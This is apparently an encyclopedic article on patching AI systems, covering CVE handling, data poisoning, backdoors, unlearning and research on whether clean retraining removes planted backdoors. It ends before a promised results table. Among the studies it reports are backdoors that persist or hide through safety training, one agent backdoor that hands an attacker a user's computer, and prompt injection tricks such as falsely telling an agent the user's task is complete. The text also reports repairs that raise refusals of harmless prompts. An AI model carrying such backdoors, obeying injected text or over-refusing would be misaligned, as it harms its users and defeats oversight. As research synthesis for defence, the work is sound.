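# Security patching of training data and inference APIs in production AI systems

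## What a patch is and which parts of an AI system can need one

A security patch is a change that removes a vulnerability from a system already in use. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to make the system do what it should not, such as reveal a password or run a stranger's program. In ordinary software, the weakness is usually in code that a programmer wrote, and the patch replaces that code. An AI system in production, meaning one that real users depend on, also runs on code, but its central part is a model, which is a set of numbers, often billions of them, that a training program computed from data. These numbers, called weights, determine the model's behaviour. A fault can be in the data, the weights, or the software through which people reach the model, and replacing code does not fix faulty data or weights.

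### The life of an ordinary patch

React is a library for building websites, and one part of it, React Server Components, runs on the website's servers. On 3 December 2025, Schaumann (2025), in *CVE-2025-55182*, relayed a report of a flaw in this component to a public security mailing list. Four versions of the component unsafely rebuilt data from incoming requests into program objects, a step called deserialisation. An attacker could send a specially built request, without logging in, and make the server run code of their choosing.

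Much of the work is usually done before such a notice appears. The person who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the supplier, who confirms it and asks the finder not to disclose it until a fix is ready. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and often reserves a CVE identifier once it has confirmed the flaw and started working on it (OpenAI, 2025).

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign an identifier to the organisation whose remit fits best, often the supplier. Once that organisation discloses the identifier, it has 72 hours to publish the CVE record. The identifier refers to the flaw, so it can be assigned before any patch exists.

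The catalogue held about 327,000 records in the spring of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). AI tools that search code for flaws are now increasing the number of reports. Speakers at a CVE Program forum in July (2026) said that checking the reports and fixing the real flaws had become the harder job. AI also helps with fixes. Chris Nims of the American bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he described needed no human changes, though people still review them.

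*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes the typical patch as a fairly simple, local change to code that corrects a programmer's mistake. The supplier tests and releases the new version, and whoever runs the software then has to apply it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, sets out the usual steps. The operator obtains the patch, checks that it is authentic, tests it, installs it and restarts the program if necessary. The operator then confirms that the patch has taken effect, and keeps checking that nobody has uninstalled it or restored an old copy of the software from a backup. If the patch breaks something, rolling back to the earlier version may be the only way to keep the service running. Testing the patch before installing it makes that less likely, but also gives attackers more time to exploit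 the flaw.

A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. It covers the time before a patch is in place, and sometimes it is the only defence available. When the React flaw became public, the hosting company Vercel quickly added rules to its web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a site. But in its *Summary of CVE-2025-55182*, Vercel told customers not to rely on the firewall and to upgrade immediately. A filter has to recognise every form an attack might take, which is unnecessary once a proper patch has removed the mistake from the code. Souppaya and Scarfone use "mitigate" more loosely, for patches and firewalls alike, but they also hold that only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate a vulnerability completely without taking away a function.

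Ordinary patches fail too. On 11 December, React (2025) announced further flaws in the same component, including one that let an attacker trap the server in an endless loop. The first fix for that flaw was incomplete.

### From training data to a filtered answer

An AI system involves more organisations than a website library does. NIST (2025) notes in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, run it and build applications on it.

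A language model's training data is mostly text from the internet. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this text, and its weights come to encode general patterns. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant or agent. Often, people write sample answers for the model to imitate and then compare answers it has produced, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer.

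Training produces a file of weights, which can do nothing on its own. Software called an inference server loads the file and computes answers to requests. Users and other programs send those requests through an interface called an inference API. Many providers also place filters before or after the model to screen requests or answers for forbidden content.

| Part | What a flaw looks like | Who can repair it | What the repair consists of |
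| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collected data | False, mislabelled or planted records | The dataset's maintainer; each developer for its own copy | Correct or remove the records and close the route they came in by |
| Pretraining | The base model learns a harmful pattern from bad text | The developer that trained it | Retrain on corrected data |
| Post-training | Bad sample answers or ratings teach the wrong behaviour | The developer, or a customer that did its own fine-tuning | Correct the examples and repeat this stage |
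| Weights | A file that someone has tampered with, or a downloaded model with hidden misbehaviour | The developer; anyone who holds a copy, for that copy | Replace the file or train the model further |
| Inference server | A coding error, for example one that lets a request run code | The software's maintainers write the patch; the operator installs it | An ordinary patch |
| Inference API | Answers that reveal too much, or missing limits on who may ask what | The provider | Change what the interface accepts and returns |
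| Filters | Harmful requests get through, or harmless ones do not | The provider or the application's developer | New rules, or a retrained filter |

Who can repair a model depends largely on how its developer releases it. If the developer hosts the model behind an API, it can replace the weights or the server once, and every user gets the change. If it publishes the weights for download, it can release corrected weights but cannot install them on anyone else's machine. Patching is harder still when customers have fine-tuned their copies. Lohn and Hoffman note that when each user's model is slightly different, it is hard to tell who is vulnerable or to write one patch for everybody.

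Weights and software are also less separate than the table suggests. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe Pickle, a format for saving models in which loading a file can run code hidden inside it. The flaw is related to the one in React. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models exploiting this flaw on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and such models were still appearing a year later. Keras, a library for building models, had a similar weakness and added a safe mode after version 2.12. For compatibility, however, it still loaded the old, vulnerable code when a model file came from an earlier version, so an attacker could bypass the patch by supplying such a file.

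### Poisoned data and honest mistakes

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker does not need to break into anything. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* uses the example of an image-sharing site whose moderation model learns partly from users' reports. People who flag harmless pictures as violent add false labels to its training data. In 2015 an antivirus company alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files to the company's collection portal as viruses so that the company's product would raise false alarms. NIST describes another way to poison large web datasets. Some of them are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content before a developer downloads it.

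A backdoor is hidden misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a well-known case that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a yellow square on a stop sign made an image classifier classify the sign as a speed limit sign. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would find it by accident. Because it is rare, a model with a backdoor can also pass an ordinary accuracy test. NIST separates backdoors from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs and needs no added trigger. The textbook chapter uses "back door" for both, so the term alone does not always identify the attack.

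Much bad data is not the result of an attack. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, an early large language model, and could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model. According to Lohn and Hoffman, the company decided that the bug was not critical enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million.

Honest errors and poisoning can need the same repair, but finding the bad records is different. A broken labelling script tends to mislabel every record it processes, which leaves a pattern to look for. A poisoner can choose records that look normal, and may send more later if the route stays open. An honest error is also not automatically a vulnerability. If mislabelled mail has trained a spam filter to treat a certain layout as legitimate, the error only reduces accuracy until a spammer notices it.

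### Why deleting a bad record does not change the model

Training adjusts the weights a little for each record, or for each small batch of records. In its simplest form, step $t$ is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, x_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the current weights, $x_t$ for the record, $L$ for a measure of how wrong the model is on that record, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error grows, so the step moves the weights the other way. When training ends, the inference server loads the final weights and has no use for the dataset. Deleting a record therefore changes what the next model will learn and leaves the current one exactly as it was.

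Subtracting the record's contribution afterwards does not work either. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record it sees (the formula above with $L = \frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$ and $\eta = 0.5$). The records are 1, 1, −5 and 1, where the −5 is a mistake. The weight goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then −2.125, and ends at −0.5625. Without the bad record it would have ended at 0.875. The bad record moved the weight by −2.875, but adding 2.875 back at the end gives 2.3125 instead of 0.875, because the bad record also changed the size of the final step. In a real model, millions of later steps may carry the influence forward.

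The sure way to remove the record's influence is to delete the record and retrain, either from scratch or from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) saved before the model trained on it. NIST calls this exact unlearning. Machine unlearning also includes methods that need less computation but only approximate this result. Lohn and Hoffman argue more generally that patches for models often fix only part of a vulnerability.

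### One service with two faults

Suppose a company hosts a text classifier that marks comments as abusive or acceptable. Some of the classifier's training data comes from a "report" button, and for months a group of users has been reporting harmless comments that mention a certain charity. The company also runs an outdated inference server with a known flaw that lets an attacker run code on it by sending a crafted request.

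After the company installs the patched server, strangers can no longer use the flaw to run code on the machine. But the new server loads the same weights file and keeps wrongly marking comments about the charity as abusive. If the company had instead removed the false reports and retrained the classifier, it would have fixed that error, but anyone could still have broken into the server. An intruder might then have replaced the new weights with their own.

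The two repairs need different checks. A version number will usually confirm that the server has the patch, but checking the weights means sending the classifier test comments, including some about the charity, and looking at the results. Rolling back to last year's weights may remove the effect of the false reports, but rolling back the server would bring back the hole. The company could also add a filter rule that accepts every comment naming the charity. That would be a poor mitigation, because the weights would stay wrong and abusive comments about the charity would now get through.

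### Which evidence exists for which part

The server flaw in this example would normally have a CVE record, but whether poisoned weights should have one is disputed. NVIDIA argues against CVEs for models in most cases in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, because CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses and models in general are open to hostile inputs. That argument is reasonable for hostile inputs but much weaker for a particular file of backdoored weights, which users could identify and replace. NVIDIA itself treats deliberate poisoning as a grey area where a CVE may be worth having. The CVE Program's rules do not rule this out. They forbid basing an assignment decision solely on a product's use of AI, and they allow a numbering authority to treat a product modified to contain a backdoor as a vulnerability.

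Most of the records concern software. According to minutes of the CVE Board, its AI working group believes that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI.

The main evidence on repairing data and weights comes from experiments. Researchers plant the poison themselves, so they know which records are bad and can measure whether a repair has worked. Inference servers that operators install themselves have vulnerability records that list affected versions and fixes. Hosted APIs have fewer public records. OpenAI, for example, generally reserves no CVE for flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. The useful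 sources for these services are often case reports by people who found a flaw and saw how the provider changed the API. Legal texts cover who must make these repairs and how quickly.

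## Theory: why a fix to a trained model is often partial

A trained model's behaviour on any one input depends on a great many weights, which also produce its behaviour on other inputs, so there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. Developers therefore tend to repair a model by example. They collect inputs that it handles badly and change the model until it handles them well, hoping that the change also fixes similar inputs and leaves everything else alone. Often the change fails to fix some similar inputs, or it alters behaviour that should have stayed the same.

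### The argument of 2022

Lohn and Hoffman described the problem early, in a March 2022 policy brief on how to report and handle vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems. They listed four ways these vulnerabilities tend to differ from those in ordinary software.

Trained models are harder to patch than ordinary software. Lohn and Hoffman's main example was image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by adding a faint pattern of noise to a picture. The winning entry in a contest to fix this weakness needed extra training on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman compared this to Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes arrived slowly and made computers slower.

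Many systems are also "inherently vulnerable", meaning that the vendor knows of a flaw and cannot or will not fix it. There may be no complete fix, or the fix may cost too much money (as OpenAI judged of the GPT-3 bug) or reduce accuracy too much. A fix may also make another attack easier. For example, a defence against pictures altered to hide a tank might help an attacker make the system detect tanks where there are none. Users of such systems are in the position of Britain's National Health Service in 2017, when the WannaCry attack hit old Windows XP computers for which no patch was available.

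Flaws can be specific to one user's model. A phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so a picture that unlocks one phone may not unlock another. A security team also cannot check such a model by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the vendor published, because the model has changed since the vendor released it.

Finally, exploits are less useful in practice. Lohn and Hoffman regarded published attacks on machine learning as warnings more than as weapons. They found that the attacks often failed and that researchers tended to assume attackers already had the access they needed. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image classifier, but a single video frame from the wrong angle could reveal it.

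They concluded that responsibility would shift from vendors to users, who would have to decide which risks to accept and which defences to add, and that flaws should therefore be reported to users as well as vendors. They also wanted researchers to publish more working exploits, because users would need them to test their own customised models and publishing them seemed less dangerous than it was for ordinary software.

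### How the four points look in 2026

Patching a model is still hard, but software fixes can also be partial, and the earlier comparison understated this. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automated code repair, tested what happened after a repair had blocked the original exploit and passed its own check. In 41 of the 99 runs that reached this stage, a further search found a way around the patch. These repairs were machine-made, and a careful maintainer may do better.

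The damage a fix can do to neighbouring behaviour does seem peculiar to trained models. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it computes an answer and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers started from 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts with similar words or structure. A good repair would make the model refuse all the harmful versions and none of the harmless prompts.

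With a method called CAST, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts, up from 31.2%, but it also refused 29.2% of the harmless ones, up from 2.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the increase in refusals of harmless prompts. In one of the best results, Qwen2.5-3B with another method, AlphaSteer, refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and only about 6% of the harmless ones, although it lost nearly five points on MMLU. All four models in this comparison were small, and the figures may not hold for the largest models.

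The loss of performance that Lohn and Hoffman described is not inevitable either. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. A standard defence is to retrain the agent on examples of the attack. In one test of this defence, the share of ordinary tasks that the small model Llama-8B completed fell from 40% to 15%. One likely reason is that agents learn to give up whenever a text looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task.

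Some training methods give the agent a single score for a whole attempt, so giving up earns the same zero as obeying the attacker. Instead, He and colleagues gave feedback on individual words and actions. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that another small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 65% of ordinary tasks after this training, up from 62%.

Many particular weaknesses are not inherent. In 2023, researchers reported that attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in languages with little training text. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested newer models in Hausa, a West African language, and found no common pattern. GPT-5.1 was still 14.6 percentage points less safe in Hausa than in English. Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher for safety in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%), and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally badly in every language.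 The paper suggests that developers had trained their models on the earlier attacks, which is plausible but still a guess. Closing the gap between languages did not make these models safe, since even Claude's better score was below 50%.

Some flaws last because a vendor may be unable to switch quickly to a better model even when it is ready, a reason Lohn and Hoffman did not list. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users. Other software in these systems relied on the model's outputs following a certain statistical pattern, which a retrained model could break. Some systems also had to keep the old model running beside the new one until the new one had processed enough data.

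The evidence that flaws differ from model to model is mixed. Canesse and colleagues listed 50 serious failures for each of eight models. Of the 309 distinct prompts on these lists, 241 appeared for only one model and 68 for two or more. These counts probably overstate the differences, because a prompt that worked on two models could still miss one model's top 50. The study also compared different models, whereas Lohn and Hoffman had customised copies of one model in mind. Many people now use identical weights through an API, so they share any flaw in those weights, but the material around the model often differs between users. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four attacks that research teams demonstrated on AI agents within ten days in July, one of which used poisoned memory. If an agent keeps separate notes for each user, an attacker can corrupt one user's agent without changing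 the weights.

The claim that exploits have little practical use has held up worst. It was reasonable for the attacks researchers were publishing at the time. AI Village's *The Spherical Cow of ML Security* similarly notes that malware built with academic methods to evade detectors is rare, because simple tricks, such as adding useless, harmless components to the file, are much easier. But Evtimov and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that crude attacks were more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop.

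Prompt injection is crude in this sense. The attacker writes ordinary sentences where an agent will read them, and doesn't have to account for camera angle or lighting. The attack can do real harm if the agent can send email or make payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for it. At least one company has also used the technique. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud's measures against abuse included sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for their operating instructions. The company says it will stop.

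This weakens the 2022 advice to publish exploits more freely, at least for agents. Users still need realistic attacks to test with, but other people can now use the same attacks.

The predicted shift of responsibility to users has only partly happened. It applies to people who run downloaded weights, but much less to customers of a hosted model, whose provider makes the repair. These customers do control which files, accounts and tools an agent can reach, which limits what a hijacked agent can do.

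### The mathematics of fixing failures one at a time

Lohn and Hoffman explained why a single repair is hard. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask how long a series of repairs takes. They call the usual practice reactive because developers fix each failure individually after users run into it. They favour a proactive approach, in which developers use each failure to identify a group of related ones and repair the whole group.

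Suppose a deployed model fails in $M$ distinct scenarios. In each round, one of the $M$ scenarios comes up at random. If the model still fails in it, the developers attempt a fix, which works with probability $p$. When $s$ failures remain, the chance that a round removes one of them is $sp/M$, so the average wait for the next success is $M/(sp)$ rounds. Adding up these waits from $s = M$ down to $s = 1$ gives the expected total:

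$$E[T] = \frac{M}{p}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{M}\right) = \frac{M}{p} H_M$$

The sum in brackets, $H_M$, is the $M$-th harmonic number, which grows roughly like the logarithm of $M$. This is the coupon collector's problem. Someone who collects cards from random packets soon has most of the set but waits a long time for the last few.

With $M = 1000$ and $p = 0.9$, the harmonic number is about 7.49 and the expected total is about 8,300 rounds. The developers fix the first 500 failures in about 770 rounds, but the last ten take about 3,250.

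Now suppose the failures fall into $K$ equal groups, and a successful repair removes a whole group. By the same reasoning, the expected number of rounds is $(K/p)H_K$. Repairing a group is presumably harder than repairing a single failure, so let $p$ be 0.5 instead of 0.9. With $K = 50$, the total is about 450 rounds. The group method would need no more rounds than the reactive one even if only about one attempt in 37 succeeded.

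These numbers somewhat overstate the difference in work. Chang and colleagues assume that each round requires analysis, retraining and redeployment, but in their set-up a round that turns up a scenario that already works needs no repair. The expected number of repair attempts is only $M/p$, or about 1,100, for single failures and $K/p$, or 100, for groups. Most of the 8,300 rounds are spent waiting for rare failures to appear, which can itself be dangerous, for instance in a self-driving car.

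They also calculate the backlog, the number of failures that developers have seen but not yet fixed. In this example it peaks at about 39 under reactive repair and about 18 under group repair. Group repair has the larger backlog at first because more of its attempts fail, but it clears the backlog sooner.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation treats every scenario as equally likely, but real failures vary in frequency, and the rarest take longer to appear than the formula suggests. It also leaves out forgetting, in which training a model on new examples brings back old failures. Both simplifications make the two methods look faster than they would be.

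The comparison's most important assumption is that developers know the groups. After seeing one failure, they have to work out which others share its cause. This is difficult because changing data, continued learning and feedback between parts of a system all obscure the root cause of a failure, according to *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a review of 60 studies by Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026). If developers cannot find meaningful groups, $K$ is close to $M$ and the advantage disappears. Chang and colleagues propose deriving the groups from written requirements, such as a driving handbook, but list how to do so as an open problem.

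A group repair in this calculation also either works completely or fails completely. The steering experiments of Canesse and colleagues suggest that a real repair often stops most but not all of the related failures, and also blocks harmless requests. The formula includes no penalty for blocking harmless requests.

Chang and colleagues illustrate their argument with two incidents involving Tesla cars. In a fatal 2023 crash, a Tesla hit a parked firetruck that had its lights on. They infer that the company probably patched this scenario, because they know of no later reports of firetruck crashes. From a 2025 incident involving a parked school bus with its lights on, they conclude that Tesla had not fixed the cause common to both incidents, which was that the car did not respond properly to public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby.

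This is the paper's inference, and the evidence for it is thin. An absence of reported crashes does not show that anyone made a patch. The cited headlines also name two different Tesla driving systems, Autopilot for the first incident and FSD for the second, which involved child-sized dummies. The example illustrates what a group of related failures might look like but does not establish what Tesla repaired.

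### When someone is searching for the failures

Fixing 990 of 1,000 equally common failures helps an honest user greatly, because only one in a hundred of these scenarios still goes wrong, but it may only delay an attacker. An attacker who tries the scenarios at random would need about 100 attempts on average to find one of the ten remaining failures, and a program can make 100 attempts quickly. An attacker who learns from each attempt would need fewer. After finding a failure, the attacker can reuse it until someone fixes it.

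A persistent attacker can defeat fixes to ordinary code too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the defender changed the source code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. The probability $p$ in the formula is therefore hard to define once an attacker is involved, because a fix that stops the original exploit may not stop the next version.

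Defenders can search too, instead of waiting for users to run into trouble. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this is enough. They suppose that there are $N$ possible attacks, that testing has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of finding any given unrepaired attack in each round, that developers repair whatever testing finds, and that later updates never undo a repair. The probability that any attack still works after $t$ rounds is then at most

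$$N(1 - \epsilon)^t$$

This falls towards zero, so the defenders eventually finish. With 1,000 attacks and a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each one in any given round, the defenders need about 9,900 rounds to be 95% sure they have repaired them all.

The result changes if the list of attacks keeps growing, as it does when a model starts to accept longer conversations or gains new tools. Suppose the list is endless and the defenders repair one attack per round, in order. They will eventually repair each attack, but after every round some attack will still work. Majumdar and Chavan use this to interpret an earlier proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. Continual updating gets around that proof only in the sense that each particular attack eventually stops working.

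A search for attacks can also easily leave some with almost no chance of being found. He et al. compared two automated tools that look for prompt injections. PISmith hijacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested it against three attacks it had not seen. The most successful of these made the model trained on the larger collection carry out the attacker's instructions in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four combinations of model and training method.

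Their explanation is that the tools kept finding the same trick. Once a tool learned to write, for example, that the user's task was already complete, it repeated that claim in new words on task after task. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. In the terms of Chang and colleagues, thousands of repairs may have covered only a few of the $K$ groups.

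He and colleagues then tried a version of group repair. Their system uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works, groups these descriptions into a small set of recurring strategies, and gives the attack tool an extra reward for any strategy not yet in the set. New strategies are added during the search, so each one earns the reward only once. After training on the results, agents almost never followed pre-written attacks. When an attacker could rewrite the injection around 250 times for each task, the attack succeeded in 0 to 10% of tasks, depending on the model.

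Zorz points out that the test was small and that the researchers deliberately made it hard by choosing 40 tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The improvement is still large, and it supports repairing by kind. The fix is strictly a mitigation, however, because a patient attacker sometimes gets past some models.

### The case for quick fixes

Chang and colleagues accept that reactive repair is fast, takes little engineering effort each time, produces visible progress, and fits the way companies already respond to incidents. If a product is causing harm, its developers need a targeted fix before they have time to study what other failures might share the cause. Reactive repair may even be enough if the possible failures are few and easy to list, or if they have little in common.

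Fast repair is more valuable when there is an attacker, because it can deter attacks that it couldn't stop. Majumdar and Chavan model security as a game in which the defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after a compromise, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for them. Faster repair may not prevent a successful attack, but it shortens the time in which the attacker profits from it. If that time is short enough, the search may no longer be worth the effort.

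AI Village notes that companies retrain models that detect spam and malware or trade in financial markets in cycles ranging from months down to hours, because the data keep changing. These fields have faced determined opponents for years, and a list of failure groups from last year would be of limited use against this month's spam. In the same article, AI Village proposes that contracts state a model's required accuracy, how to measure it, and how quickly the vendor must act when the model falls short.

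Developers can make a quick fix without changing the weights. Retraining on a single bad example may not change a model that has learned from millions of others, and AI Village suggests overriding the model's answer by hand in such cases. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the deployed model alone and add separate defences around it, which engineers could update as soon as they learned of a new attack. Developers can then take longer over the group repair, provided that they do not treat the temporary rule as a permanent fix.

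## Experiments: does further training remove the effects of poisoned data?

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned records is the sure way to remove their effects, but the developer must know which records were poisoned, and retraining a large model is expensive. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data costs much less and doesn't require identifying the poisoned records. Developers of AI assistants already do something similar when they post-train a pretrained model, so if this removed the effects of poisoned pretraining data, they would have little left to repair.

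Training a large model further on clean data may barely change the weights that a backdoor depends on, because the backdoor responds to a trigger that clean data may not contain. In the earlier example of a model with one weight, further training would work because every record affects that weight. The mistaken record left the weight 1.4375 below its proper value, and each further correct record would halve that gap, leaving about 0.001 after ten.

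### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of text.

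A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Adding clean text therefore did not weaken the attack. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

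Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoors. The team planted a backdoor in Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, that made it switch from English to German. They then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they could not explain the pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

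In a separate run, they inserted five batches of poison near the end of Pythia's pretraining, then trained on about 1,000 clean batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. If that continued, each further drop of the same size would take several times as much training as the last. The clean training also made the backdoor harder to notice. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language at phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so, but the real trigger often still worked.

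Clean fine-tuning did better in experiments by Souly and colleagues. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also imitated safety training. Because the poison made models answer in German, they taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 100 examples brought it below 30%, but not to zero.

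This test made the repair easier, because the people who wrote the clean examples knew the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they regarded the earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive.

### Two results from 2024

The best-known earlier evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors and then gave them ordinary safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers. They also survived reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from a score, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the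 models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it. Larger models kept their backdoors more often. Supervised fine-tuning worked best of the three, especially on smaller models.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a real attacker would have that kind of access, and poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models on clean data.

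Three of the four attacks survived further training. One made the model produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Another made it reveal text from its prompt, and a third, which needed no trigger, made it favour certain products or repeat false facts. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive, possibly because safety training works directly against that behaviour. An attack counted as surviving if it left any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, which is a modest standard.

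### A backdoor that stopped working and came back

A success rate near zero can mean that the backdoor is gone, or that it is still in the weights but no longer affects the answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give some evidence for the second possibility. They began by poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and poisoning 2% of these (90 examples) was enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

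The next stage was preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The researchers tried two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs to favour the better answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then trains the main model to earn high scores. When the pairs were clean, either method reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero in every model.

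The researchers also poisoned the preference pairs, using the same trigger. After DPO with 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs poisoned, the smallest model complied with every harmful request containing the trigger. This result alone does not prove that the first backdoor survived, because poisoned pairs can plant a new one. With clean fine-tuning data and 1.5% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time. Sanderson and colleagues compare the two cases as different splits of a total "budget" of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they do not add up to the same number of poisoned examples.

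The PPO results are better evidence. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on its own, but combined with the poisoned fine-tuning data, it sharply raised the success rate in the larger models. In Llama-3 8B, the trigger made answers more harmful only if both stages contained poison. The poisoned fine-tuning must therefore have left something in the weights that the second stage could build on. A developer who tested the model after clean preference training would have found almost no sign of it. Sanderson and colleagues therefore write that clean preference training "deactivates rather than eliminates" the backdoor, which makes it a mitigation and not a patch by the definitions used earlier.

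Reviving the backdoor was not easy, however. The smallest model resisted the combined attack under PPO. When the two stages used different triggers, as they would if two attackers were unaware of each other, the first trigger had only a small effect after poisoned DPO and no measurable effect after poisoned PPO. Adding a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO also prevented PPO from reviving the original backdoor. More clean training may therefore remove a deactivated backdoor for practical purposes.

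### A backdoor that survived three clean stages

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a much worse result for clean training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for the user's computer. The hidden behaviour was to write a command that would give an attacker control of that computer.

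Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with answers that a program could check. After each stage, the researchers gave the agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, 32 times each. They tested two triggers. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it. The other was a kind of ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request.

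The figures below are percentages for the 4-billion-weight model, averaged over three training runs.
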